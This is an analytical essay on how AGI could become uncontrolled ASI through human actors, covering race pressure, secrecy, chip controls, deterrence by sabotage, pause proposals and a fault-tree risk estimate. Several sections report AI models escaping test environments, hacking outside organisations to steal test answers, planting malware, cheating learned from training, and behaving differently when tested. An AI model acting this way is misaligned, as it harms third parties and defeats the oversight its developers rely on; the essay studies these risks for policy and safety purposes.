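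The model assumes that caution always slows a team down, but some safety work makes a system more useful, since both customers and generals want an AI that does what they ask. The model also assumes that there is a single winner and that every team dreads a disaster, so it doesn't describe a nihilist. Its percentages should not be taken literally, but the basic mechanism is plausible. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies acknowledged in an open letter that competition makes it hard for any one company or country to slow down, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*.

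Leading laboratories have no obvious advantage here, because they are also in the race. A state at war is probably under more pressure to hurry, since it could lose territory or its independence by moving too slowly. A founder with one close competitor is under about as much pressure as a laboratory. A small terrorist cell is under the least, unless it fears an imminent police raid.

### Misjudging a system that outsiders have not tested

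A secret project can't invite outsiders to test its system. Its members may then mistake a lack of bad news for evidence of safety.

Suppose a system does something dangerous once in 1,000 tasks. A small team that tries 300 tasks has a 74% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the team then runs 250 copies that each do 100 tasks a day, it should expect 25 dangerous actions a day. A laboratory and its outside testers might try 5,000 tasks, and would have less than a 1% chance of missing the problem.

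More testing helps less if the system behaves better when it recognises a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Long tasks also produce failures that short tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures during limited internal use of a long-running model that existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access and added monitoring before restoring limited use. A holder without that monitoring might have seen only that the model finished its tasks.

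Laboratories keep secrets too. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports Christiano's complaint that companies hold the key information about how fast AI is improving. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes his view that current risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough to notice when things start to go wrong. But a laboratory can at least let outsiders in without exposing a crime, unlike a terrorist cell or a founder planning a coup.

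### What subordinates don't tell a dictator

A dictator can order many tests and still not hear the results. If bad news has to pass through five levels of officials, and each level has a 70% chance of passing it on, it reaches him 17% of the time. In an organisation with three levels and a 90% chance at each, it reaches the top 73% of the time.

In 1958, during the Great Leap Forward, Chinese officials competed to report record harvests. The government announced 375 million tonnes of grain when the real figure was about 200 million. It took grain from villages based on such reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. Many local officials knew the figures were false, but saying so could end their careers.

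Secrecy also kept Soviet reactor operators from learning about a dangerous flaw. In 1983, tests in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise a reactor's power instead of lowering it. The operators at Chernobyl, who ran the same type of reactor, did not understand this danger when they pressed the emergency shutdown button in April 1986. An AI project could make a similar mistake if the people who knew a shutdown procedure didn't work were afraid to say so.

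Dictators can protect themselves to some extent by setting up rival inspectors and rewarding those who find faults. They also have good reason to fear an AI that disobeys them. Xi Jinping warned in July 2026 that humans must keep AI from evading their control, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*. Stalin's government tolerated physics that party philosophers had denounced, because it needed its atomic bomb to work. But a disloyal AI might pass every demonstration, so testing might not expose it as quickly as it would expose a faulty bomb.

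A dictator might also ask the AI what his officials are hiding. That would help if the officials were deceiving him, but if the AI were, he would have given it control over the last reports he could have used to find out.

A founder faces a milder version of this problem. His employees can resign without going to prison, but their shares may be worthless if the project stops. Laboratory employees have the same conflict of interest, but are more likely to have colleagues, journalists and outside testers who will listen to them.

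### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face during an internal hacking test. The Center for AI Safety reports that the models, without being told to, left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. They also hacked other companies and compromised the data of another company's customer. The models were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised.

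Anthropic then checked its own records and found that several Claude models had hacked into three organisations, the first as early as April. One of the models put malware in a software repository and tried to access money without authorisation. The Korea Times reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August. The damage appears to have been limited, and the companies were still able to stop the models, so none of these incidents was a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it.

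Christiano considers the Hugging Face attack a warning about takeover. According to the introduction to his published lectures, the attack followed almost the same arc as a takeover attempt, but the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He thinks training makes models want high scores, and that penalising cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%, though he calls any such number subjective. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three, according to Infobae.

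An essay in the Breakthrough Journal offers a more mundane explanation. Its two authors, who say they have no special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. They argue that the models had learned in training that undetected cheating is rewarded, and that OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and huge amounts of computing power in a poorly secured test environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. They compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits, and find no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards.

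Both accounts say that the models learned to cheat because training rewarded it, but they disagree about how far that behaviour will go in more capable systems. The essay is persuasive about this attack, since better security might have prevented it and the two steps missing from Christiano's arc are large. But whether the models had a will of their own matters less than the essay implies. A system that has learned to remove whatever prevents a high score could do the same to a human supervisor without wanting power for its own sake.

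The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. According to the Korea Times, the report also saw early signs of some of these capabilities and called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". The danger would come from systems that could evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down, according to Inside Privacy's article on the report. The July disclosures strengthen the evidence that systems can evade oversight. They are much weaker evidence of the other two abilities, because the agents were trying to get test answers and the companies could still switch them off.

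### From careful laboratories to careless holders

The essay's main reassurance is that the companies had removed safeguards and set unusual tasks. That is a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary customer's chatbot, but it offers no reassurance about a criminal gang that runs an open-weight model. The gang would want the safeguards off and would give the model illegal tasks every day, so its normal working conditions could match those of an extreme test at OpenAI.

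In the AISI test, agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, which gives a very rough idea of how often this happens. At that rate, a cell that ran ten such tasks would have a 57% chance of at least one unauthorised action. The runs were hacking challenges under unusual conditions, so the rate could be far lower in other work. A group with much weaker models might also see less of this behaviour because its models were less able to carry it out.

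Laboratories also run far more agents than a cell could, which gives rare failures more chances to occur. They have disclosed some of these failures, whereas a criminal gang would keep its failures secret. The incidents therefore can't show whether careless holders have more accidents per task than laboratories. But skilled staff and a strong commercial interest in avoiding embarrassment were not enough to prevent these accidents, and a careless holder would usually have less of both.

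Hugging Face detected the autonomous attack before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI said days later that its models were responsible. A careless holder of an AGI might also get their first warning from a victim, if the victim could work out who to warn.

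## Who could notice and stop it

Someone else might be able to stop a system even if its holder no longer can. They would have to notice the project, understand what it is, and act in time. The table gives rough judgements about five parties that might intervene.

| Intervener | When it could act | Likely warning | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before anyone else has a copy | Months before a release, perhaps none before a theft | Thieves, holders of published weights, its own chief executive |
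| Chip and cloud suppliers | When a holder buys or rents compute | Months for a large order, very little for a small rental | States that make their own chips, cells that need only a few |
| The holder's own government | At any step on its territory | Days to years, depending on who reports what | Its own secret projects, holders abroad |
| Rival states | While a large project is under way | A year or more for a new data centre, much less for work on existing chips | Small groups, private companies that look ordinary |
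| Defenders with stronger AI | Mainly after an attack or escape | Possibly none | Attackers in fields where defence is slow |

A small group with a published AGI could evade most of those who might notice and stop it, leaving the group's own government and whoever has to defend against the results.

### Keeping systems and chips from dangerous people

Governments have long tried to keep enriched uranium away from terrorists and small pariah states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want them to treat advanced AI in the same way. They propose three levers:

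- AI security covers a developer's own service. The developer trains models to refuse dangerous requests, filters what goes in and out, and checks who its customers are.
- Information security protects model weights and research ideas.
- Compute security means knowing where every advanced chip is and who has it.

A developer can watch a suspicious customer for weeks and then close the account. It can also give a verified virologist more access than an anonymous user. These controls don't apply to people who run the model on their own machines.

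Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose information security aimed at stopping well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, not the most capable states. They consider it implausible that companies could keep those states out, and think that trying would drive away foreign researchers whom the companies need. They would also have countries agree not to publish the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist. These measures make sense if the main danger is a terrorist with a pathogen, but they do much less to stop an authoritarian state from stealing an AGI to build an ASI.

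Compute security would require sellers to hold a licence that names the buyer and covers later transfers, and inspectors would check that the chips were still in place. Chips could also report their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and stop working unless the supplier regularly renewed their authorisation. In the smuggling cases, this might have exposed the diversion within days, whereas prosecutors established it only after the chips had reached China. But the system would not flag a billionaire who bought his chips legally, because a chip's location doesn't show what its owner intends to do with it. Older chips without these features would also stay in use for years.

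### Governments at home

A government can inspect buildings, seize equipment and arrest people, but it usually needs someone to tell it where to look. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed how prepared 24 countries were, using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses. In the rest, a company hit by an unusual attack might not know whom to tell, and officials might not connect it with a similar attack elsewhere.

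Barnett recommends that developers report their systems' capabilities, any incidents and their chip inventories to the government, and suggests resident inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. Inspectors would be particularly useful against a founder with secret plans, because the founder couldn't fire them, but they would be of little use if the government itself was running the project.

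### Deterrence by sabotage

If a state is close to building an ASI, its rivals have reason to be afraid. The state could lose control of the ASI and endanger everyone, or keep control and might then be able to dominate everyone else. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to sabotage such a project before it succeeds, and expect the threat of sabotage to deter most attempts. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which any attacker can expect a devastating reply.

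A state would respond in escalating steps, starting with spying, then moving to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally threats against other targets. Protecting a project would be hard, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one. To keep a crisis from turning into a war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to make these steps clear in advance, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish an ASI project from an ordinary commercial service. The resulting standoff would give states time and a motive to agree on verification.

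thezvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that this is already the default situation. Deterrence works only if every state believes that its rivals take superintelligence seriously, will escalate to stop it, and will either succeed or start a total war. North Korea gambled that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear programme, and was right. The United States considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but did not do so. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country had nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

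Suppose a rival has an 80% chance of detecting a project, a 50% chance of then deciding to act, and a 70% chance of succeeding if it acts. It would stop the project only 28% of the time. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang could reply that only one rival needs to succeed. Three independent rivals with these odds would stop the project 63% of the time, but real rivals would not be independent, because they would see much the same evidence and fear the same retaliation.

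Even successful sabotage might only cause a delay. thezvi questions what a few months of sabotage would achieve, and expects sabotage to become harder as AI takes over more of the work and error checking. The speed of research could also leave rivals too little time to respond. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang give the example of automated research that runs ten times as fast as today's. If a rival took ten months to notice, debate and act, that research would have made more than eight years' worth of progress at the present rate.

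MAIM is also designed for large, visible projects, usually run by states. A billionaire's company looks like any other AI company, and a foreign government would need very good evidence before attacking it. A cell that rents 160 chips has no data centre to watch. Deterrence requires an opponent with something to lose, and an omnicidal group might welcome a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that deterrence works only on rational actors, so they rely on nonproliferation for everyone else.

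The threat of sabotage could increase the risk of an accident, because it gives a government a reason to hide its project, admit fewer outside testers and finish quickly.

### Limits on training compute

An alternative is for states to agree not to build ASI until they know how to do it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, measured in FLOP:

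- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the coalition would have to approve and monitor the run.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training would be illegal.

The upper limit is about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. If each H100 did 10^15 useful operations a second, about half its maximum speed, 16 of them would take two years to reach the upper limit.

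Better algorithms would weaken these limits. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, then after two years a training run at the upper limit could match one that would take nine times as much compute today. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training.

Scher and colleagues aim to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. The timing is crucial because an AGI that needed only 16 chips per copy might run on a cluster too small for the coalition to monitor. If such a system leaked, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones.

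Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their proposed agreement does not yet exist, and that it would delay useful AI, give up America's lead, create some risk of authoritarian abuse and perhaps expose secrets to inspectors. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang object that armed forces want the capabilities a halt would forbid, and will continue in secret unless somebody can verify compliance and threaten force. The proposed agreement includes verification, but inspectors would need access to secret military sites, where a state is most likely to refuse them.

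### Which failures governments could reverse

Barnett, who co-wrote that proposal, has also examined what would make such restraint impossible, rating 15 possible failures by how easily governments could reverse them.

| Barnett's rating | Failures |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued progress in algorithms; new methods, including getting more from a model by running it for longer; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of an AI that can operate without humans |
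| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes, such as a war between the United States and China |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of inspections; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

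Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any model that could help build a more harmful successor, or that someone could modify to do so. A proto-ASI could therefore meet the definition before it had hurt anyone.

The ratings are judgements, and the reversible failures are more serious than they seem. In Barnett's analysis, a refusal of inspections or a way to defeat monitoring could directly lead to someone developing a dangerous model. A new government might later admit inspectors, but it could not prove that every copy of the model was gone.

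Barnett finds no clear points of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. He therefore wants governments to start tracking chips now and keep chip production concentrated, without yet imposing a halt. Someone who doubts the danger could still support these measures, because they would keep a halt possible with relatively little burden.

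### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society should prioritize strengthening the systems that attackers target over preventing the spread of AI. An email provider, for example, can block a fraudulent message whether or not an AI wrote it. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments can't keep AI in a few hands for long, and that trying to would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

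Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 that there is an "adaptation buffer" between when a frontier model first gains a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes cheap and widespread. She thinks society should use this time to prepare, rather than try to prevent an inevitable spread with ever more intrusive controls.

Both arguments are strong when the attackers are criminals or terrorists whose AI is somewhat behind the frontier. Better security for the water supply protects against any attacker, including unknown ones. But Toner's buffer may be short. Open-weight models have recently lagged the frontier by about four months, which is long enough to patch a popular browser but not to develop and stockpile new vaccines.

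Nonproliferation controls can allow more time to build resilience, so the two approaches are partly complementary. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution but gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The main disagreement is over how much freedom and openness to give up for that time.

Resilience is a weaker defence against ASI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades and doubt that it will escape human control. If they are right, society will have time to adapt to each new ability. But if someone with an AGI turned it into an ASI in two years, defenders would have to prepare for attacks they can't yet imagine, from a system that might look for a way round every safeguard they build.

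### Would stronger AI in responsible hands contain it?

The leading laboratories and governments would probably have better AI than a rogue actor with AGI, and far more of it. Whether that advantage is enough depends on what the defenders have to do.

Whether defenders can stop a software attack depends on how quickly owners install fixes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that browsers such as Chrome receive frequent updates, whereas power and water systems may run flawed software for years because they can't shut down for updates or the supplier has gone out of business. If a hospital network has 1,000 flaws and the defenders' AI gets 99% of them fixed, ten remain. An attacker with a 20% chance of finding each one has an 89% chance of finding at least one, compared with 20% if only one flaw remained. Better AI helps defenders find flaws, but someone still has to shut down and replace the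 old machines.

In biology, attackers have an even greater advantage, because people have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine however quickly an AI designs it. If cases of a new disease doubled every week, a ten-week delay would mean about a thousand times as many cases. Masks, clean air and early detection could slow the spread before a vaccine is ready, so there is a good case for having them in place beforehand.

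Defenders do better when a rogue system has to compete with them directly. A system whose goal is to rule must acquire money, chips and influence, and stronger AIs could outbid it, expose it or cut off its accounts. But a system whose only goal is to kill may need to succeed just once. So the claim that stronger AI will contain a rogue system is more convincing when the system belongs to a would-be dictator than when it belongs to a cult that wants to kill everyone.

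The defenders also have to find the system and be able to trust their own AI. If their models share the system's training flaws, those models may miss the same warning signs or behave badly in the same situations. If no human can follow the contest, the people who started the defence may have no good way to tell whether their side is winning.

### The slowdown dilemma

Slowing down would give the leading developers more time to make their systems safe and secure. But it would also help less careful rivals catch up, unless those rivals had to slow down too.

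On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would postpone the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). He said no incident had caused the delay. The company was moving engineers from capabilities work to safety work, and training sensitive models on isolated computers to make theft harder. Smaller research projects continued, so the delay would set progress back by less than six weeks.

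If Anthropic had made no progress during those six weeks while the best open-weight developers kept their pace, it would have lost about a third of a four-month lead. In the race model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman proposed, a leader can be cautious only in proportion to its lead, so time spent on safety now could reduce how cautious the leader can be later, in this case by about a third.

Security may justify some of the delay, since a rival that steals the weights can erase the entire lead at once. In this example, the delay would be justified by this alone if it cut the chance of theft by about 35 percentage points. That is a large reduction, but the calculation leaves out every other benefit, including a lower chance that the next model escapes or that a terrorist gets a copy.

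How much a six-week delay by the leader helps a rival also depends on the rival. A group with 1% of the leader's compute would probably be years behind anyway, so the delay would hardly matter to it. A well-funded company or state just behind the leader would gain much more. If it had been copying the leader, though, it would gain less than it would in a simple race, because it would have to make its own advances once it caught up.

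Longer pauses need wider agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If China paused too, it might take a couple of years for anyone else to catch up. A pause by both countries would therefore be long enough if the necessary safety work took one year, but a pause by the United States alone would not. If the work took five years, only a global agreement would allow enough time.

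If companies kept building data centres and publishing better methods during a long pause, anyone who broke the agreement could advance very quickly, and so could everyone else when the pause ended. A pause on training therefore has to cover at least some research and chip production, which makes it harder to negotiate and enforce.

Given these figures, short delays with specific security goals are easy to defend, but a pause of a year or more by one country is not, unless its lead is much larger than it appears or its rivals are likely to stop too.

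### What companies and governments have agreed

In September 2026, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed slower development within a single day (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Nine days later, a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of an illegal agreement that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Whatever its merits, the case shows why companies might prefer a law requiring them to slow down over an agreement among themselves.

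On the day Anthropic announced its delay, Amodei also called for a law requiring audits, independent evaluators inside companies and a 60-to-90-day pause before a new model could help develop the next one. He wanted the government to have the power to block training or releases. OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, reports these proposals and notes that the September calls had led to no new laws.

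David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture" because only large companies could afford its fixed costs. Anthropic does have an interest in rules that hold back competitors. Exempting small models would answer much of his objection, but an exemption based on size alone could cover a small model that had learned from a dangerous large one.

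A limit also needs a measure of progress that rivals can check. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models improved during the first stage of training, and proposed using it to set the pace. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. On its own, it would miss gains from later training, better tools or running more copies, which matter most to someone who has a model but can't afford to train a new one.

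In the United States, six companies have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to adopt minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they do, the auditors might catch accidents like those of the summer, but the accord doesn't bind anyone who hasn't signed it.

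The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said the talks would include methods of testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed on 19 November that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This second agreement addresses one way of losing control but doesn't limit how capable AI systems may become.

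At the same summit, Trump rejected any global regulation that might restrain AI, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Washington had tightened its controls on China's access to AI technology days earlier, and Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Chip controls can slow a rival without its consent, so the leader loses less of its lead if it pauses, but they also make it harder to get that rival to agree to inspections.

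The incident channel could save days if one country noticed an escaped system running in the other. A government might still hesitate to report that its own best model had escaped, because its rival would then know there was a copy it could take.

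## Putting the steps together in a worked estimate

Every step from an AGI to an uncontrolled ASI might be possible even if the whole path is unlikely. Risk analysts combine such steps in a fault tree, a diagram that traces a disaster back to the events that could cause it. An AND gate joins events that must all happen, and an OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough. For example, a warehouse burns down if a fire starts AND the sprinklers fail, and a fire can start through bad wiring OR a dropped cigarette. If the yearly chance of a fire is 2% from the wiring and 1% from a cigarette, and the sprinklers fail one time in ten, the warehouse has about a 0.3% chance of burning down each year.

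### Barrett and Baum's fault tree

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree that begins with a "seed AI", meaning one that can improve itself repeatedly. A catastrophe requires an ASI to gain a decisive strategic advantage AND to use it to do enormous harm. Each half depends on three conditions, so six must hold:

- Self-improvement can produce an ASI at all.
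- Somebody builds a seed AI.
- Containment, meaning anything that keeps the AI from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters the ASI from acting on unsafe goals.

Researchers disagree about several of these steps. Some doubt that humans could ever build a seed AI. Others have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative on its own. Critics reply that an AI with a goal as simple as playing chess might hoard the world's resources to play better.

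The choice of gate can affect the estimate as much as the conditions do. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail "or" if containment of the finished ASI fails. But their next sentence says the AI must become superintelligent and then also escape containment, which describes an AND gate. If each safeguard independently has a 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails is 75% with an OR gate and 25% with an AND gate. They say they don't know which gate is right for the measures that might make an AI's goals safe, and label those gates "AND/OR?".

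Two parts of the tree cover people who would not cooperate with safety work. An adversary, such as a rogue team member, a competing project or a misguided governing body, can cause attempts to give the AI safe goals to fail. Containment can also fail because the builders never use it. They may be unable to, think it would not work, or want the ASI to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

Someone who wants to kill everyone would deliberately meet two of the six conditions. Suppose a careful laboratory has a 30% chance of failing to contain an ASI and, independently, a 30% chance of failing to make the ASI's goals safe. The chance that it fails at both is 9%. For a builder who wants both failures, the chance is close to 100%, or about eleven times as high. But that builder still has to produce an ASI, which is much easier for the laboratory.

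Barrett and Baum treat every event in their model as either true or false and assign no probabilities, because they thought that estimating them properly would take much more research. They also say little about who the builders are, so a careful company and a doomsday cult both fall under "seed AI is created". They suggest a review board as one remedy for reckless projects, but accept that it might overlook a secret project. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, also traces how several AI risks could unfold step by step without giving their probabilities.

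### A worked example with invented numbers

An assessor can adapt the tree to a human-driven path by starting from an attempt, meaning a serious effort by someone outside the most careful laboratories to turn an AGI into an ASI. Motive then determines the number of attempts. The numbers in this example are invented to show how the calculation works and are not estimates of the real risk.

The first step is an OR gate, because the person can build a system, steal one or receive one. If the chances are 8%, 10% and 15%, at least one route works with probability 1 − 0.92 × 0.90 × 0.85, or about 0.3. The later steps have these chances, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened:

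- 0.5 of running the system at scale
- 0.05 of reaching ASI
- 0.5 of losing control of it, by accident or on purpose
- 0.2 that nobody stops it.

The product is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.00075, or about one in 1,300. With twenty independent attempts, the chance that at least one completes every step is 1 − (1 − 0.00075)^20, or about 1.5%.

That figure is the chance of an ASI that nobody controls or stops, which may differ from the chance of a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assume in their model that humanity losing control of its future is not in itself catastrophic. If half of these systems went on to cause a catastrophe, the chance of a catastrophe would be about 0.7%.

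The estimate is a product, so doubling any one number doubles the result, and the numbers that matter most are those that could be wrong by the largest factor. The table changes one number at a time. The low and high values are also invented, but they are further apart where the evidence in earlier sections is weaker.

| Number | Starting value | Low and high values | Chance that at least one attempt succeeds |
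|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the system | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.5% to 4.4% |
| Running it at scale | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6% to 2.4% |
| Reaching ASI | 0.05 | 0.005 to 0.5 | 0.15% to 14% |
| Losing control | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.6% to 2.7% |
| Not being stopped | 0.2 | 0.05 to 0.8 | 0.4% to 5.8% |
| Number of attempts | 20 | 5 to 100 | 0.4% to 7.2% |

The estimate depends far more on the chance of reaching ASI than on any other step. The range is so large because nobody knows whether a project with modest compute can keep improving its system. A much better estimate of how often people lose control would change the answer very little.

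With twenty attempts, the chance ranges from 0.002% when all five probabilities are at their low values to over 99% when all five are at their high values, so the total of 1.5% deserves little trust. The calculation is more useful for deciding what to investigate first and for checking whether someone's confident conclusion depends on one number they have not defended.

### Which condition stops which actor

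No real actor has the same chances at each step as the imaginary one. The next table gives a rough judgement of the condition most likely to stop each of four actors. It assumes that an AGI with enough compute can become an ASI, since otherwise all four would fail for that reason.

| Actor | Condition most likely to stop it | Reason | What could remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist cell | Running the system at scale | It can afford only a few copies, even if somebody publishes an AGI | Years of falling computing costs |
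| Insider at a developer | Running the system at scale | He may be able to copy the weights, but has no chips | A recipient who has them |
| Billionaire | Reaching ASI | He can pay for staff and chips, but probably has far less compute than the leaders | A cheap new method, or a pause that only the leaders obey |
| Authoritarian state | Losing control | It may manage all the earlier steps, but it wants to keep control and can pay for safety work | A close race, or officials who hide bad news |

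Once an insider has passed on a copy, the chance of completing the remaining steps depends on the recipient. The same leak is therefore far more dangerous if it reaches a government than if it reaches a cell.

The entry for the state is less reassuring than it looks, because the worked example counts the attempt as a failure if a dictator builds an ASI and keeps control of it. That outcome could still be bad for the people he rules and for neighbouring countries.

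Because of these differences, the number of attempts can also mislead. Suppose nineteen of the twenty come from weak groups with a chance of one in 10,000 each, and the other comes from a state with a 2% chance. The total is about 2.2%, and the state accounts for roughly nine-tenths of it. An assessor would learn more by studying that state than by counting the weak groups more accurately.

### How these estimates go wrong

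The most common mistake is to multiply the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent. Suppose half of all attempts come from strong actors with a 55% chance of passing each of the first three steps, and half from weak actors with a 5% chance. The average at each step is 30%, so an assessor who multiplies the averages gets 2.7%. The correct chance of passing all three is 8.3%, because the actors who pass the first step are mostly strong ones, who are likely to pass the next two as well. An assessor who cannot say which actors a probability applies to has probably made this mistake.

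A single event can also affect several steps. Chin distinguishes linear pathways, in which one thing leads to the next, from non-linear ones, in which small failures interact and cause others. A war might make a government more willing to steal a system, give it more chips and test it less, and rivals might be too busy to intervene. If the war raised each of the five probabilities in the worked example by half, their product would be 7.6 times as large.

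Treating separate attempts as independent can instead make the total too high, as it can with the number of holders. Suppose the 0.05 chance of reaching ASI reflects a 10% chance that projects of this kind can work at all and a 50% chance that each succeeds if they can. A thousand attempts then give a total of 10% instead of 53%. This is a reason to estimate Barrett and Baum's first condition, whether self-improvement can produce an ASI at all, separately from the chances of any particular project.

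A second mistake is to split a path into so many steps that any product looks tiny. Fifty steps with a 90% chance each give 0.5%. A.Q. Khan's career selling nuclear technology would have looked impossible if someone had described it beforehand in fifty steps. People are reluctant to give any step a 99% chance, even when the earlier steps make it nearly certain, and these small underestimates compound when the steps are multiplied.

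Splitting one step of the worked example into several could make the estimate too low. Five parties might stop the system: its developer, chip suppliers, the holder's own government, rival states and defenders with stronger AI. If an assessor gives each a 50% chance of failing and multiplies, the chance that all five fail is only 3%, compared with 20% in the example. This treats the failures as independent, but a project well hidden from one party is probably well hidden from most of the others. An assessor can check for this error by merging a few steps, estimating the merged step from scratch and seeing whether the answer changes.

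Assessors can also leave out routes. One who considered only theft would put the chance of getting a system at 10%, and the total for twenty attempts would fall from 1.5% to 0.5%. Each number might be sensible, so the arithmetic would not reveal the omission. Barrett and Baum guard against this by adding an "other" branch in many places, for causes that nobody has thought of. The worked example has no such branch. It also ignores disasters that happen before anyone reaches ASI, such as a group using an AGI or a proto-ASI to kill a great many people.

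Finally, a vivid story can seem more likely than a vague one, although each added detail makes the story less likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, even though an invasion of Poland was only one of the ways a break in relations could happen.

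The story of the engineer who gives an AGI to a rich acquaintance has the same effect. It is easy to picture, but it almost certainly won happen in exactly that way. Its probability is a very poor guide to the probability that someone passes on a system and a later holder loses control. An assessor who starts with a story should remove the names and motives one by one and check that the estimate rises each time.

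### What experts have estimated

Expert opinion offers a rough check on a calculation like this if the experts answered a similar question. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of AI risks. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see the other answers and the reasons for them, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

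The study covered 24 kinds of risk. For each risk in their own field, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period up to 2030. They did this once assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk. The table shows the average chance of catastrophic harm for the risks closest to a human-driven path.

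| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics, including races between states | 16.6% | 7% |
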